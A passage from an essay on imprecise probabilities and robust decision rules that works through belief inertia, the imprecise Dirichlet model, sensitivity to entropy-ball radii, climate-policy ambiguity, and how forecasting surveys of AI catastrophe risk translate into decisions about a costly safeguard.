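The predictions from the set of all priors do not converge as data accumulate. After 50 trials without the event, the prior with γ = 0.95 and λ = 900 gives the event a 90% probability on the next trial, since (0.95 × 900)/(900 + 50) = 0.9. After 5,000 such trials, that prior gives about 14%, but the one with γ = 0.95 and λ = 90,000 gives 90%. For any record and any probability between 0 and 1, some prior in the set gives that probability, so the range of predictions is still 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

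One suggested remedy is to exclude priors that are extreme before any evidence arrives. The philosopher James Joyce mentioned it in 2010 without endorsing it, and Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that it fails. Suppose she keeps only Beta priors whose γ lies between 0.1% and 3%. After 50 clean trials, or even a million, a prior with γ just under 3% and a huge λ still gives a probability just under 3%, while the predictions from priors with small λ have fallen almost to zero. The clean record has widened her range from 0.1–3% to 0–3%, and under maxmin she goes on buying the safeguard forever. Vallinder's theorem shows that the same happens for any starting interval of this kind, because a limit on γ does not rule out large values of λ.

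### Accepting inertia or escaping it

Joyce accepts the result. He argues that someone who really knows nothing about a coin's bias also has no settled view about how a run of heads should change her mind, and that she needs such a view before she can learn. Bradley says much the same about the vacuous set, where inertia is "not a bug, it's a feature".

Vallinder replies that inertia then spreads to almost everything. Joyce uses sets of priors because he thinks a credence should not go beyond the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, this standard admits nearly every prior. It may exclude those that violate the Principal Principle, under which a person who knows an event's chance should adopt it as her credence, but she still has to find out the chance. She might infer a coin's chance of landing heads from its symmetry, but only if she already knows that the coin's size and the time of day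 make no difference, and her probability for that claim also runs from 0 to 1. Asking an expert would likewise require her to know who the experts are. So every claim that her evidence neither proves nor refutes keeps a range of 0 to 1.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the evidence alone to determine the set. A Bayesian may also hold a stubborn prior but doesn't have to, whereas on Joyce's view a rational person must include every such prior.

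Several repairs try to remove the stubborn priors after the evidence arrives. One discards any prior that gave too low a probability to what happened, much as Hill suggested. The prior with γ = 0.95 and λ = 900 gave 50 clean trials a probability below 10⁻⁵⁶, so almost any threshold would remove it. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and that the set may end up empty. How an agent divides up the evidence can matter as well. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a prior fixes the yearly probability of catastrophe at 3%. If she learns about a clean century all at once, the prior is removed, because it gave that century a probability of 4.8%. If she updates every year, the prior gives each clean year a probability of 97%, so no number of clean years will remove it.

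Moss (2020) argues in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* that the set as a whole must not prevent learning. Bradley answers that a requirement on each member is enough, because the set converges if every prior in it has a λ below some fixed maximum.

Martin and colleagues replace Bayes' rule. They measure uncertainty with possibilities instead of probabilities. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two separate possibilities, not their sum. Their method needs no prior and has guaranteed error rates over repeated samples. They apply it to predicting the next trial after an unbroken run of successes. The method escapes inertia, but like the earlier confidence limits, it assumes independent trials with a constant chance of success.

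### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The standard repair is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley published in 1996. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it admits every Beta prior with λ equal to a chosen number s and leaves γ free. Admitting smaller values of λ as well would not change the bounds. After h events in n trials, the lower and upper probabilities of the event on the next trial are

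h/(n + s) and (h + s)/(n + s).

With no trials, the lower and upper probabilities are 0 and 1, so the model starts with the same range for the next trial as the vacuous set. After n trials, the range has width s/(n + s), so it takes s observations to halve the initial width. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains s as a number of unseen observations. The upper probability is the value we would get if all s of them had produced the event, and the lower probability is the value we would get if none had.

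The same formula works when nobody knows what the possible outcomes are. In Walley's example, someone draws six marbles from a bag of unknown contents, and one is red. With s = 2, the probability of red on the next draw lies between 1/8 and 3/8, however many colours she lists. A uniform prior would give 1/4 if she listed "red" and "other", and 1/5 if she listed four colours. The centre of the vacuous set also changed when she split "no catastrophe" into several outcomes.

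If the event has not occurred in n trials, its upper probability is s/(n + s). With n = 50, this is 1.96% for s = 1 and 3.85% for s = 2. The safeguard breaks even at a probability of 2%, so a maxmin decision maker declines it with s = 1 and adopts it with s = 2.

| s | Upper probability after 50 clean trials | Clean trials needed to decline under maxmin | Clean trials needed to decline under minimax regret |
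|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96% | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.85% | 99 | 49 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 197 | 97 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 491 | 241 |

Only trials relevant to the catastrophe she fears count toward n. If there are none, n is zero and the upper probability is 100% for every s, the same result she got from detection tests when she had no data.

### What kind of judgment is the choice of s?

Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. If s is close to zero, then after a single trial the model gives a probability close to 1 that every later trial will turn out the same way. If s grows without limit, the set becomes vacuous and "You never learn anything!" There is a good statistical argument for making s at least 1. In 1964 A. R. Thatcher looked for a prior whose predictions match the usual confidence limits. He found that no single prior matches both the upper and lower limits, but a different prior matches each. Those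 two priors are the extremes of Walley's set with s = 1. With two outcomes, setting s to 2 also includes Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/52, or 1.92%, after 50 clean trials.

The argument for a ceiling is much weaker. Bernard says only that large values make the conclusions too weak, and someone worried about catastrophe might not consider that a fault.

Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) faced this choice in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, which studies systems with redundant components that may fail together. In one example with four components, 35 of 36 recorded failures involved a single component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. After these data, a prior recommended by an earlier analysis gives a probability of about 0.1% that a failure disables all four components, while a uniform prior gives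 2.5%. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming" and use Walley's model instead, with values of s from 1 to 10. If γ is left free, the upper probability rises from 2.7% at s = 1 to 21.7% at s = 10. They can narrow the probability range by also asking the analyst for bounds on γ, but those bounds are direct judgments of probability. They also find that the corresponding choice matters less for a component's overall failure rate, where zero counts are less of a problem, so s has the most influence over events that have never been recorded.

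Bradley regards the choice of s as an attitude to epistemic risk, meaning how readily a person jumps to conclusions. Every fixed s gives prices that avoid sure loss, do not depend on the order of the trials or the labelling of outcomes, and converge on the truth. Principles like these therefore cannot select one value, and Bradley thinks it would be too strict to demand a single correct one.

But s also fixes probabilities that have nothing to do with taste. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) points out that Walley's model starts out ignorant about the outcomes without being ignorant about the chances behind them. Consider the next two trials, before any data. Under a Beta prior, the probability that the event happens in exactly one of them is

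2γ(1 − γ)λ/(λ + 1).

This probability is largest when γ is one half, so the upper probability is s/(2(s + 1)). That is 25% for s = 1, 33% for s = 2 and 45% for s = 10. Someone who chooses s = 1 therefore commits herself, before seeing any trials, to a probability of at most 25% that two trials will turn out differently. This is a one-sided probability judgment, even if she chose s because she likes to learn quickly. If she thinks 30% is a reasonable probability for two different results, her s is too small.

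### Serious, realistic and negligible possibilities

A decision maker may prefer to exclude priors with a verbal description. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on an online forum, describes the set as the distributions "you find plausible" but gives no test of plausibility. Other common terms are "serious" and "realistic".

Levi's idea of a serious possibility needs no likelihood threshold, because a state of the world is seriously possible for someone if it is consistent with everything she takes to be certain. Winning the lottery is a serious possibility for a person who holds one ticket in ten million. But the test applies to states of the world, not to their probabilities. Both the catastrophe and its absence pass, and the test does not exclude any probability between 0 and 100% for the catastrophe. To dismiss a state, she must be certain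 that it will not occur, which is a stronger judgment than calling it improbable.

She could call a possibility realistic if someone can describe how it would come about, as an engineer might trace a path from a stuck valve to a meltdown. Describing mechanisms can expose dangers that nobody had thought of, but this test still requires judging probability. People can describe a path to almost any outcome if they allow enough coincidences, and someone who rejects a story because it needs five of them is judging it improbable. The word "realistic" itself sometimes expresses a probability. British intelligence analysts, for example, have used "realistic possibility" for a chance of roughly 40% to 50%.

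A mechanism also shows only that a catastrophe could happen, so it does not help her choose between a prior of 3% and one of 60%. Vallinder gives an example of how people make such choices. He knows that his friend Jakob loves spicy food and sometimes orders phaal, an extremely hot curry. A probability of 0.9 that Jakob will eat it tonight is clearly too high, and 0.001 is clearly too low, though he has no information about chances that would prove either. He can see this without a precise credence or a general threshold, but rejecting 0.9 as too high is still a one-sided probability judgment.

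The last option is an explicit cut-off for negligible probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He argued that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. With a fixed cut-off, whether a risk counts as zero depends on the period over which it is measured. A yearly risk just below 1 in 10,000 counts as zero, but over 300 years it adds up to almost 3%.

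A cut-off at the break-even probability for the period the safeguard covers would avoid this arbitrariness. But to apply it, she has to judge whether the probability of catastrophe is below 2%, which is the same judgment she would make by setting her upper bound there.

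## How far conclusions move when the bounds move

People who disagree about a bound may still make the same choice. In the running example, everyone whose upper bound is above 2% buys the safeguard under maxmin, whether the bound is 3% or 30%. How much a change in the bounds matters depends on how quickly each option's worst case gets worse as the set grows, and on whether this happens faster for one option than for another.

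### Contamination and the worst outcome

Under epsilon-contamination, the worst prior puts all of the weight ε on the worst possible outcome. If an option's expected loss under the baseline is m and its largest possible loss is M, its worst-case expected loss is

(1 − ε)m + εM = m + ε(M − m).

This is a straight line in ε. With a baseline of 1%, declining the safeguard has an m of 10 units and an M of 1,000, so each percentage point of ε adds 9.9 units to its worst case. Adopting has an m of 11 and an M of 902, so each point adds 8.91 units. Declining starts 1 unit lower, and the gap shrinks by 0.99 units with each point, so the two are equal at the ε of about 1.01% found earlier. The slope depends almost entirely on the worst outcome. If the catastrophe cost 10,000 units, each point of ε would add 99 units to declining's worst case.

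The line is straight only if the contaminated distribution applies once. Suppose the catastrophe has a baseline probability of 1% a year and the same contamination affects each of 50 years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 39% under the baseline, 63% when ε is 1% and 78% when ε is 2%, so the first percentage point of ε raises that chance by more than the second does. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) gives a general formula for the initial slope in such cases.

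### Entropy balls and the spread of losses

For an entropy ball with a small radius η, Lam proves that the worst-case expected loss is approximately

m + √(2η × variance),

where the variance is that of the loss under the baseline. The worst prior in the ball multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(βℓ), where ℓ is the loss, so bad outcomes gain probability at the expense of good ones. When β is small, this raises the expected loss by about β × variance and uses up about β² × variance/2 of relative entropy. The ball allows η of relative entropy, so β is √(2η/variance), and the expected loss rises by √(2η × variance).

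The worst case rises with the square root of the radius, so the first small amount of doubt has the largest effect. Increasing the radius from zero, which means no doubt, to 0.001 raises the worst case about as much as increasing it from 0.001 to 0.004. The effect also depends on how widely an option's losses vary, so the worst case hardly changes for an option with a nearly certain loss.

The approximation can understate the worst case when the loss is rare and large. With a baseline of 1%, the loss from declining has a variance of 9,900. At a radius of 0.0001, the formula gives a worst case of 11.4 units, which is almost exact. At a radius of 0.019, it gives 29.4 units, while the true figure is about 35. Lam's next term, which accounts for the skew of the losses, adds about 6 units and removes most of the error. The error matters near the break-even point, where the decision changes at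 a radius of 0.0039 but the square-root formula gives 0.0051.

Lam also shows that an error repeated in every period doesn't average out. Over 100 independent periods, the standard deviation of the total loss is 10 times that of a single period, but if the same misspecification affects every period, the worst-case increase is about 100 times that of a single period.

A little robustness can nevertheless reduce expected utility only slightly when a choice can be adjusted gradually. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, chose portfolios of 10 assets from 50 months of returns, using a penalty on distant models. In tests on resampled data, a moderate amount of robustness cut the variance of the investor's results by 42% and lowered expected utility by only 0.07%. They prove that something similar holds for a wide class of smooth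 problems. But the conventional confidence levels of 90% to 99% gave very conservative portfolios in this example. The safeguard can't be adjusted gradually, since the decision maker either buys it or doesn't.

### Heavy tails

Lam's formula requires the probability of very large losses to fall at least exponentially fast. For many real losses, it falls more slowly. Insurers often use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normal, and Pareto distributions have even heavier tails. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer prove in *What's in a ball?* (2015) that, for baselines like these, the worst-case expected loss is infinite over every entropy ball, however small its radius.

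For example, suppose the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, so the expected loss is about 1.65. A Pareto distribution with density 1/x² for losses x above 1 has an infinite expected loss, because the integral of 1/x from 1 upwards is infinite. But its relative entropy from the baseline is only about 0.92, because relative entropy depends on logarithms, which grow much more slowly than the losses.

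Consider a mixture of 0.1% of the Pareto distribution and 99.9% of the baseline. Relative entropy is convex, so the mixture's is at most 0.1% of 0.92, or 0.00092. The mixture therefore belongs to a ball of radius 0.001, and its expected loss is infinite. With a small enough weight on the Pareto distribution, the mixture would fit into any smaller ball. Applying the square-root formula here by mistake would give a worst case of about 1.75.

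Reducing the radius doesn't help, since Kruse and colleagues show that small balls contain the same variety of tails as large ones. The analyst can instead change the measure of distance. Polynomial divergences, which penalise large ratios between two distributions more heavily, give a finite worst case around a lognormal baseline. But those balls contain no distribution with a Pareto-type tail, so using them rules out a danger that may have worried her. Kruse and colleagues propose measures in between and apply one to the severity of solar flares, which matters for the safety of astronauts. For these measures the analyst chooses a number θ, and the set then contains, roughly, the distributions under which the loss raised to the power θ has a finite average. Choosing θ therefore means judging how quickly the probability of extreme losses falls.

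Another remedy is to cap the loss. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, argue that almost every applied problem has some limit, and suggest US GDP as a limit for financial losses. The cap largely determines the answer. In the lognormal example with a radius of 0.001 and a cap of one million, the ball includes a prior that moves a probability of about 1 in 87,000 to the cap, which raises the expected loss from 1.65 to about 13. With a cap of ten million, a similar prior raises it to about 84.

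The running example avoids infinite losses only because it fixes the loss from the catastrophe at 1,000 units. If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss from a catastrophe, that figure is another bound that someone has to defend.

### Sets of climate models

Climate economists have applied these methods. Heal and Millner (2015) note that climate scientists routinely represent their knowledge with a set of probability distributions and that choosing between the underlying models cannot be entirely objective.

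Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*, put ambiguity of this kind into DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. They used empirical estimates of the distribution of climate sensitivity and applied the smooth model, so they varied the planner's aversion to ambiguity rather than the bounds of a set. The value of cutting emissions rose with aversion, and rose very sharply in some plausible cases. In those cases, aversion to ambiguity affected welfare about as much as other, better-studied welfare parameters did.

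Millner, Dietz and Heal showed in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010) that greater ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the best level of abatement, depending on the model. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) reports that in a model by Peixin Liu and colleagues, aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or damage increases abatement, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement reduces it. An analyst who uses a wide range for damage and a single figure for cost has therefore favoured abatement before making any calculation. *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (2023) covers both sides by making its planner uncertain about climate sensitivity, damage and the progress of green technology.

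Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, compared 100 models that combine five socioeconomic scenarios, two climate models, two dates at which large-scale carbon removal becomes feasible, and five damage functions, which translate warming into economic losses. They found the best emissions path for each model, tested each path in every model, and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. That path reaches net zero in 2050, and warming under it peaks at 2.2 degrees on average across the models, compared with 2.6 degrees across all combinations of paths and models. A policy that maximises expected welfare with equal weight on every model reaches net zero nearly 30 years later.

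Rennels and colleagues attribute this gap to regret aversion, but another of their results makes that doubtful. They also looked for the path with the smallest average regret, which stays close to the minimax path until both reach net zero in 2050. A path's average regret is the average of the best welfare available in each model minus the average welfare the path produces. The first average is the same for every path, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected welfare when both weight the models equally. Two policies chosen by the same criterion therefore reach net zero almost 30 years apart. The most likely reason is that one had to come from the 100 candidates, each designed for a single model, while the other could follow any feasible path.

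Among those candidates, switching from average to maximum regret barely changed the policy for the first 25 years, so a government deciding what to do before 2050 could leave the choice between the two criteria unresolved. The policies diverge afterwards, with emissions becoming net negative several decades later under average regret than under maximum regret.

The list of models probably matters more. The largest regrets occur where warming slows economic growth permanently, and only one of the five damage functions includes this effect. Across all the models, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount causes four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and about 15 times as much at the maximum. Equal weighting gives the growth function a weight of 20%, but under minimax regret it can dominate the choice. Rennels and colleagues' main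 findings held under a higher discount rate and a different regret criterion, but dropping this function would be a more revealing test. They also had to cap the function's gains at 500%, where earlier work had used 100%, because without a cap it gave some cold countries gains of thousands of times their baseline income.

A bound on climate damage can also depend heavily on ethics. *Meta-emulation* (2025) relates estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne, to the assumptions behind them. One assumption is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which an analysis discounts welfare simply because it comes later. Raising it by one percentage point lowers the median estimate by 66 dollars per tonne of carbon and the 95th percentile by 329 dollars. If a planner uses the 95th percentile as an upper bound, that bound therefore moves about five times as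 far, in dollars, as the median. Two planners who agree about the climate may set different upper bounds because they value the welfare of future people differently.

### Plotting the decision against the radius

An analyst who can't justify a single radius can show results for a range of them. Watson and Holmes plot each option's worst-case expected loss against the radius and look for where the lines cross. With a baseline of 1%, the loss at a radius of zero is 10 units for declining the safeguard and 11 for adopting it. The lines cross at a radius of 0.0039, where both losses are 20 units. At a radius of 0.041, the loss is 50 units for declining and 47 for adopting.

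In one example, Watson and Holmes compare a public vaccination programme with the status quo, using a fictitious model with 28 parameters. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses vary more, so vaccination has the better worst case even when the entropy ball's radius is very small. They then reweight the simulated outcomes at random many times and count how often each option has the lower expected loss. Vaccination never does so in more than half of the reweightings, even when the reweighting is severe. The results differ because the worst case over an entropy ball allows only for errors that make an option look too good, while random reweighting allows for errors in both directions.

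In Watson and Holmes's second example, the options are breast cancer screening schedules that differ in starting age and interval. Starting at 59 and screening every 15 months has the lowest expected loss, but another schedule becomes the best choice at a tiny radius. However, the leading schedules have nearly the same expected loss. Watson and Holmes say that such a problem lacks "decision robustness", because a small error in the model can change which option is best, but has "loss robustness", because choosing the wrong one adds little loss. A plot that marks only where the choice changes would not show how little the loss differs.

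They acknowledge that choosing the radius remains an open problem. *Statistical Science* published their article in 2016 with comments from other statisticians, some of whom doubted that entropy balls were suitable at all. Robert and Rousseau argue in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* that a fixed radius can give a false impression of robustness when there is a lot of data. Suppose an analyst's estimate has a standard error of 1/√n after n observations. By the square-root formula, a radius of 0.02 lets its mean shift by 0.2/√n, which is 0.02 after 100 observations and 0.002 after 10,000. This allowance for error keeps shrinking even if the model is wrong in a way that more data do not correct.

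Robert and Rousseau also find entropy balls too abstract for anyone to set the radius by intuition, and suggest setting limits on some quantity of interest instead. They object that the worst prior changes with the option under consideration, so a person's beliefs seem to depend on what she is about to do. This is a serious problem if the worst prior is meant to describe belief, but less so if it only tests each option. They agree that the method makes most sense for a choice between a few options, such as the one about the safeguard.

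### The smallest change that reverses the choice

An analyst can reduce the plot to one number, the radius at which the recommendation changes. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) explains that finding the worst case in an entropy ball is the inverse of finding the distribution closest to the baseline that meets some condition. So the analyst can find the radius by looking for the prior closest to the baseline under which the other option is at least as good. For the safeguard, this prior gives the catastrophe a probability of 2%.

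In other problems, the two options may do worst under different priors, so the crossing point on the plot may not be where some prior first favours the other option. Watson and Holmes therefore also plot the worst-case difference between two options' losses.

| Baseline probability | Reversing ε | Reversing radius | Periods of data needed to tell 2% from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.90% | 0.041 | 73 |
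| 0.5% | 1.51% | 0.0128 | 230 |
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.0039 | 770 |
| 1.5% | 0.51% | 0.0008 | 3,900 |

The last column helps to interpret the radius. It gives roughly how many independent periods it would take for the data typically to favour 2% over the baseline by 20 to 1, if the true probability were 2% per period. This number is the logarithm of 20, divided by the radius. With a baseline of 1%, a record shorter than several hundred periods is unlikely to distinguish the two probabilities this clearly.

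An adviser who reports the ε or radius at which the conclusion reverses must also state her baseline. The reader doesn't need the baseline if she instead reports the probability at which the conclusion reverses, which is 2% in every row.

Gotoh and colleagues describe a related approach, in which the decision maker sets a target and picks the option that meets it over the largest set. As in the info-gap method, she specifies a requirement instead of a bound.

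### Leamer's extreme bounds

The economist Edward Leamer proposed a similar form of reporting for statistics in 1983. He complained that researchers tried many regressions and published the ones they liked. In the simplest version of his extreme bounds analysis, a researcher divides the possible explanatory variables into those that belong in every regression and those that are doubtful. She runs the regression with every combination of the doubtful ones and reports the highest and lowest estimates of the effect she is studying. Ten doubtful variables require 1,024 regressions.

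Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. Under some views about which variables were doubtful, the highest and lowest estimates both showed deterrence, but under others the estimates ranged from fewer murders to more. The method exposes fragile conclusions well, but the researcher still chooses the list of doubtful variables, which is also a bound.

Ross Levine and David Renelt applied the method to economic growth in 1992 and found that very few variables were robustly related to it. Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected in 1997 that a single contrary regression among thousands was enough to fail a variable. He used the whole distribution of estimates, gave more weight to regressions that fitted the data better, and found that 22 of 59 variables passed. To relax a test that depended on the extremes, he had to say which regressions deserved more attention, and his weights work like probabilities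 over models.

### What the reader still has to judge

An analyst can report a reversing probability of 2% without saying how likely the catastrophe is, but readers must decide whether to admit priors above 2% before they can act on the report. This leaves the judgment to the reader instead of the analyst, which is often an improvement, especially when the reader is a minister or a voter who will have to answer for the decision. It also lets people with different bounds use the same report.

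Suppose the share of the risk that the safeguard removes is also uncertain. The safeguard is worth its price when the probability of catastrophe multiplied by that share exceeds 0.2%. If the probability starts at 1% and the share at 10%, the choice reverses if the probability doubles to 2%, if the share doubles to 20%, or if both increase by a factor of about 1.41. To call one of these the smallest change, the analyst has to decide how large an error in the safeguard's effectiveness is equivalent to a given error in the probability. She can avoid that decision by reporting every combination that reverses the choice. With two uncertain quantities, these combinations form a curve that is easy to read, but with the 28 parameters of the vaccination model, nobody could read the result.

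## Setting and testing bounds for AI catastrophe

Advanced AI has never caused a catastrophe, so analysts who want a range for the probability of one usually begin by asking people for estimates. They have to choose whom to ask, how to define the event, which answers to discard and how to combine the rest. Any of these choices can move a bound across 2%, the probability at which the safeguard breaks even.

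### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The most thorough attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran it for 169 people from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. Some participants were specialists in AI or other risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams, gave written reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, so the institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

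In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report how widely forecasts varied when AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Extinction was defined as a fall in world population to below 5,000. The median AI expert gave 3%, while a quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, with an upper quartile of 1% and a lower quartile indistinguishable from zero on the published chart. Few participants changed their minds, although they were paid to persuade each other.

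Later surveys also differ widely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a median of 5% for an outcome like human extinction, though the figure was 10% for one of the four questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

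The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides the newest estimates, from a survey in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A similar question in 2022, which did not specify the pace of progress, produced medians of 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The panels and questions differ, so the figures do not prove that experts have become less worried. But they show no sign that nearly four years of fast progress have pushed the median far above its 2022 level.

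### Applying the 2% threshold

Suppose the decision maker turns these results into ranges and applies them to the safeguard, which costs 2 units and removes a tenth of the probability of losing 1,000. Assume that the safeguard works until 2100, the date the forecasts use.

| Source of the range | Range | Midpoint | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts' middle half, extinction (2022) | 0.25% to 12% | 6.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
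| Superforecasters' middle half, extinction (2022) | About 0 to 1% | 0.5% | Decline | Decline |
| The two groups' medians, extinction (2022) | 0.38% to 3% | 1.7% | Adopt | Decline |
| Sceptical and concerned groups, existential catastrophe | 0.12% to 20% | 10.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Experts' medians for slow and rapid progress, death of a tenth of humanity (2026) | 2% to 10% | 6% | Adopt | Adopt |

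With the AI experts' range, the worst-case expected loss is 120 units for declining the safeguard and 2 + 108 = 110 for adopting it. The largest regrets are 10 units for declining and 1.75 for adopting, so both rules lead to adoption. The superforecasters' range lies entirely below 2%, so both rules lead to declining. With the range between the two medians, the worst-case expected losses are 30 units for declining and 29 for adopting, so a maxmin decision maker adopts. But the largest regrets are 1 unit for declining and 1.62 for adopting, so a minimax-regret decision maker declines.

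People can give AI catastrophe a low probability and still take it seriously. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra 10,000 dollars among several existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Someone with a credence of 0.38% would refuse the safeguard at 2 units but accept it at 0.3.

The length of protection also matters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* spreads each forecast from the tournament evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78), which converts a 12% probability of extinction to about 0.16% a year. If 2 units bought only one year of protection, every range in the table would fall below the threshold.

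### Whose estimate, and of what event

Track records do not yet help a decision maker choose between AI experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups did about equally well. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, also from the institute, reports that accuracy on these questions was not correlated with beliefs about existential risk. Superforecasters also do not always expect slower progress than experts do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

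The bounds could also come from the participants who best predicted other participants' answers. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median probability of extinction was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%. The safeguard would be rejected at every probability between those two figures. But the top fifth of experts contained only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they predicted other superforecasters well. Superforecasters are a small community that has discussed forecasting at length, so their scores may reflect familiarity with colleagues more than insight into AI.

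The definition of the event can matter as much as the choice of panel. In the tournament, replacing extinction with the death of more than 10% of humanity raises the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to 2.13%, which is above the break-even probability. However, that break-even probability assumes a loss of 1,000 units. If a catastrophe short of extinction causes a loss of only 100 units, the break-even probability for that event alone is 20%.

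The decision maker can account for both extinction and lesser catastrophes by adding their expected losses. Extinction is one of the ways more than a tenth of humanity could die, so subtracting its probability from the superforecasters' median for catastrophe leaves 1.75% for lesser catastrophes. The expected loss is then 0.38% × 1,000 + 1.75% × 100, or about 5.6 units. The safeguard removes a tenth of that, less than 0.6 units, so it still costs more than it saves. The AI experts' medians of 3% and 12% give an expected loss of 39 units, of which the safeguard saves 3.9. Changing the definition of catastrophe therefore changes the verdict for superforecasters only if the decision maker leaves the loss unchanged.

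For a much smaller event, the order reverses and superforecasters give a higher probability than experts. The 2026 survey asked about an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes 100 billion dollars in damage. The median superforecaster gave a probability of 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to do serious harm but are much more doubtful that the harm would grow into extinction.

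Definitions of catastrophe can also leave out what some people fear most. The project that produced estimates of 20% and 0.12% counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not qualify, although many people would regard it as an existential catastrophe.

The answer format can change a result enormously. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 30 million. AI researchers' answers varied far less across the four questions in AI Impacts' survey. Still, analysts should not treat a figure from one survey format as a fixed feature of what people believe.

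### Discarding and averaging answers

Some participants in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* excludes those answers as "nonsensical", which leaves a lowest estimate of roughly 1 in 100 billion by 2100. Excluding them makes no practical difference for the safeguard, because the maxmin rule doesn't depend on the lower bound here and the midpoint hardly moves when that bound rises from zero to 1 in 100 billion.

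Discarding high answers is different because it can change the choice. The AI experts' upper bound is 12% only because the analyst drops the highest quarter of their forecasts, some of which were far higher. That doesn't change the choice for this panel. At least half of the experts gave 3% or more, so a maxmin decision maker adopts the safeguard under any trimming that keeps the median. Among superforecasters, dropping the top quarter lowers the upper bound to 1%, and the decision maker does not adopt the safeguard. Keeping even one forecast above 2% would reverse that choice.

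An analyst could defend trimming a few extreme forecasts as protection against typing errors and careless answers. But a quarter of a panel is unlikely to have made such errors after months of discussion. If she discards that many forecasts, she is either judging them not credible or following a convention that other analysts might not share.

Pooling replaces the whole range with one figure. On the tournament questions that now have answers, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this benefit extends to existential risk from AI. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't remove a bias that forecasters may share.

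The decision about the safeguard can depend on how the groups' estimates are averaged. The arithmetic mean of the concerned group's 20% and the sceptical group's 0.12% is about 10%, which favours the safeguard. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is the square root of their product. It is about 1.5%, which does not favour the safeguard.

Very low forecasts can dominate a geometric mean, although they are harmless when the analyst uses a range. Suppose three people give 1%, 3% and 10%, so that their geometric mean is 3.1%. A fourth person who gives one in 100 billion lowers it to about 0.013%, and one who gives exactly zero lowers it to zero. The arithmetic mean falls only from 4.7% to 3.5% in either case. An analyst who uses geometric means therefore has to decide whether an extremely low forecast is a considered opinion.

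Some researchers try to bring experts' opinions closer together before combining them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel that used the Delphi method in late 2025. Experts rated each risk anonymously, saw their colleagues' reasoning and revised their ratings over three rounds. This process can expose misunderstandings and reduces the pressure to conform, but the range of opinions can narrow without becoming more accurate.

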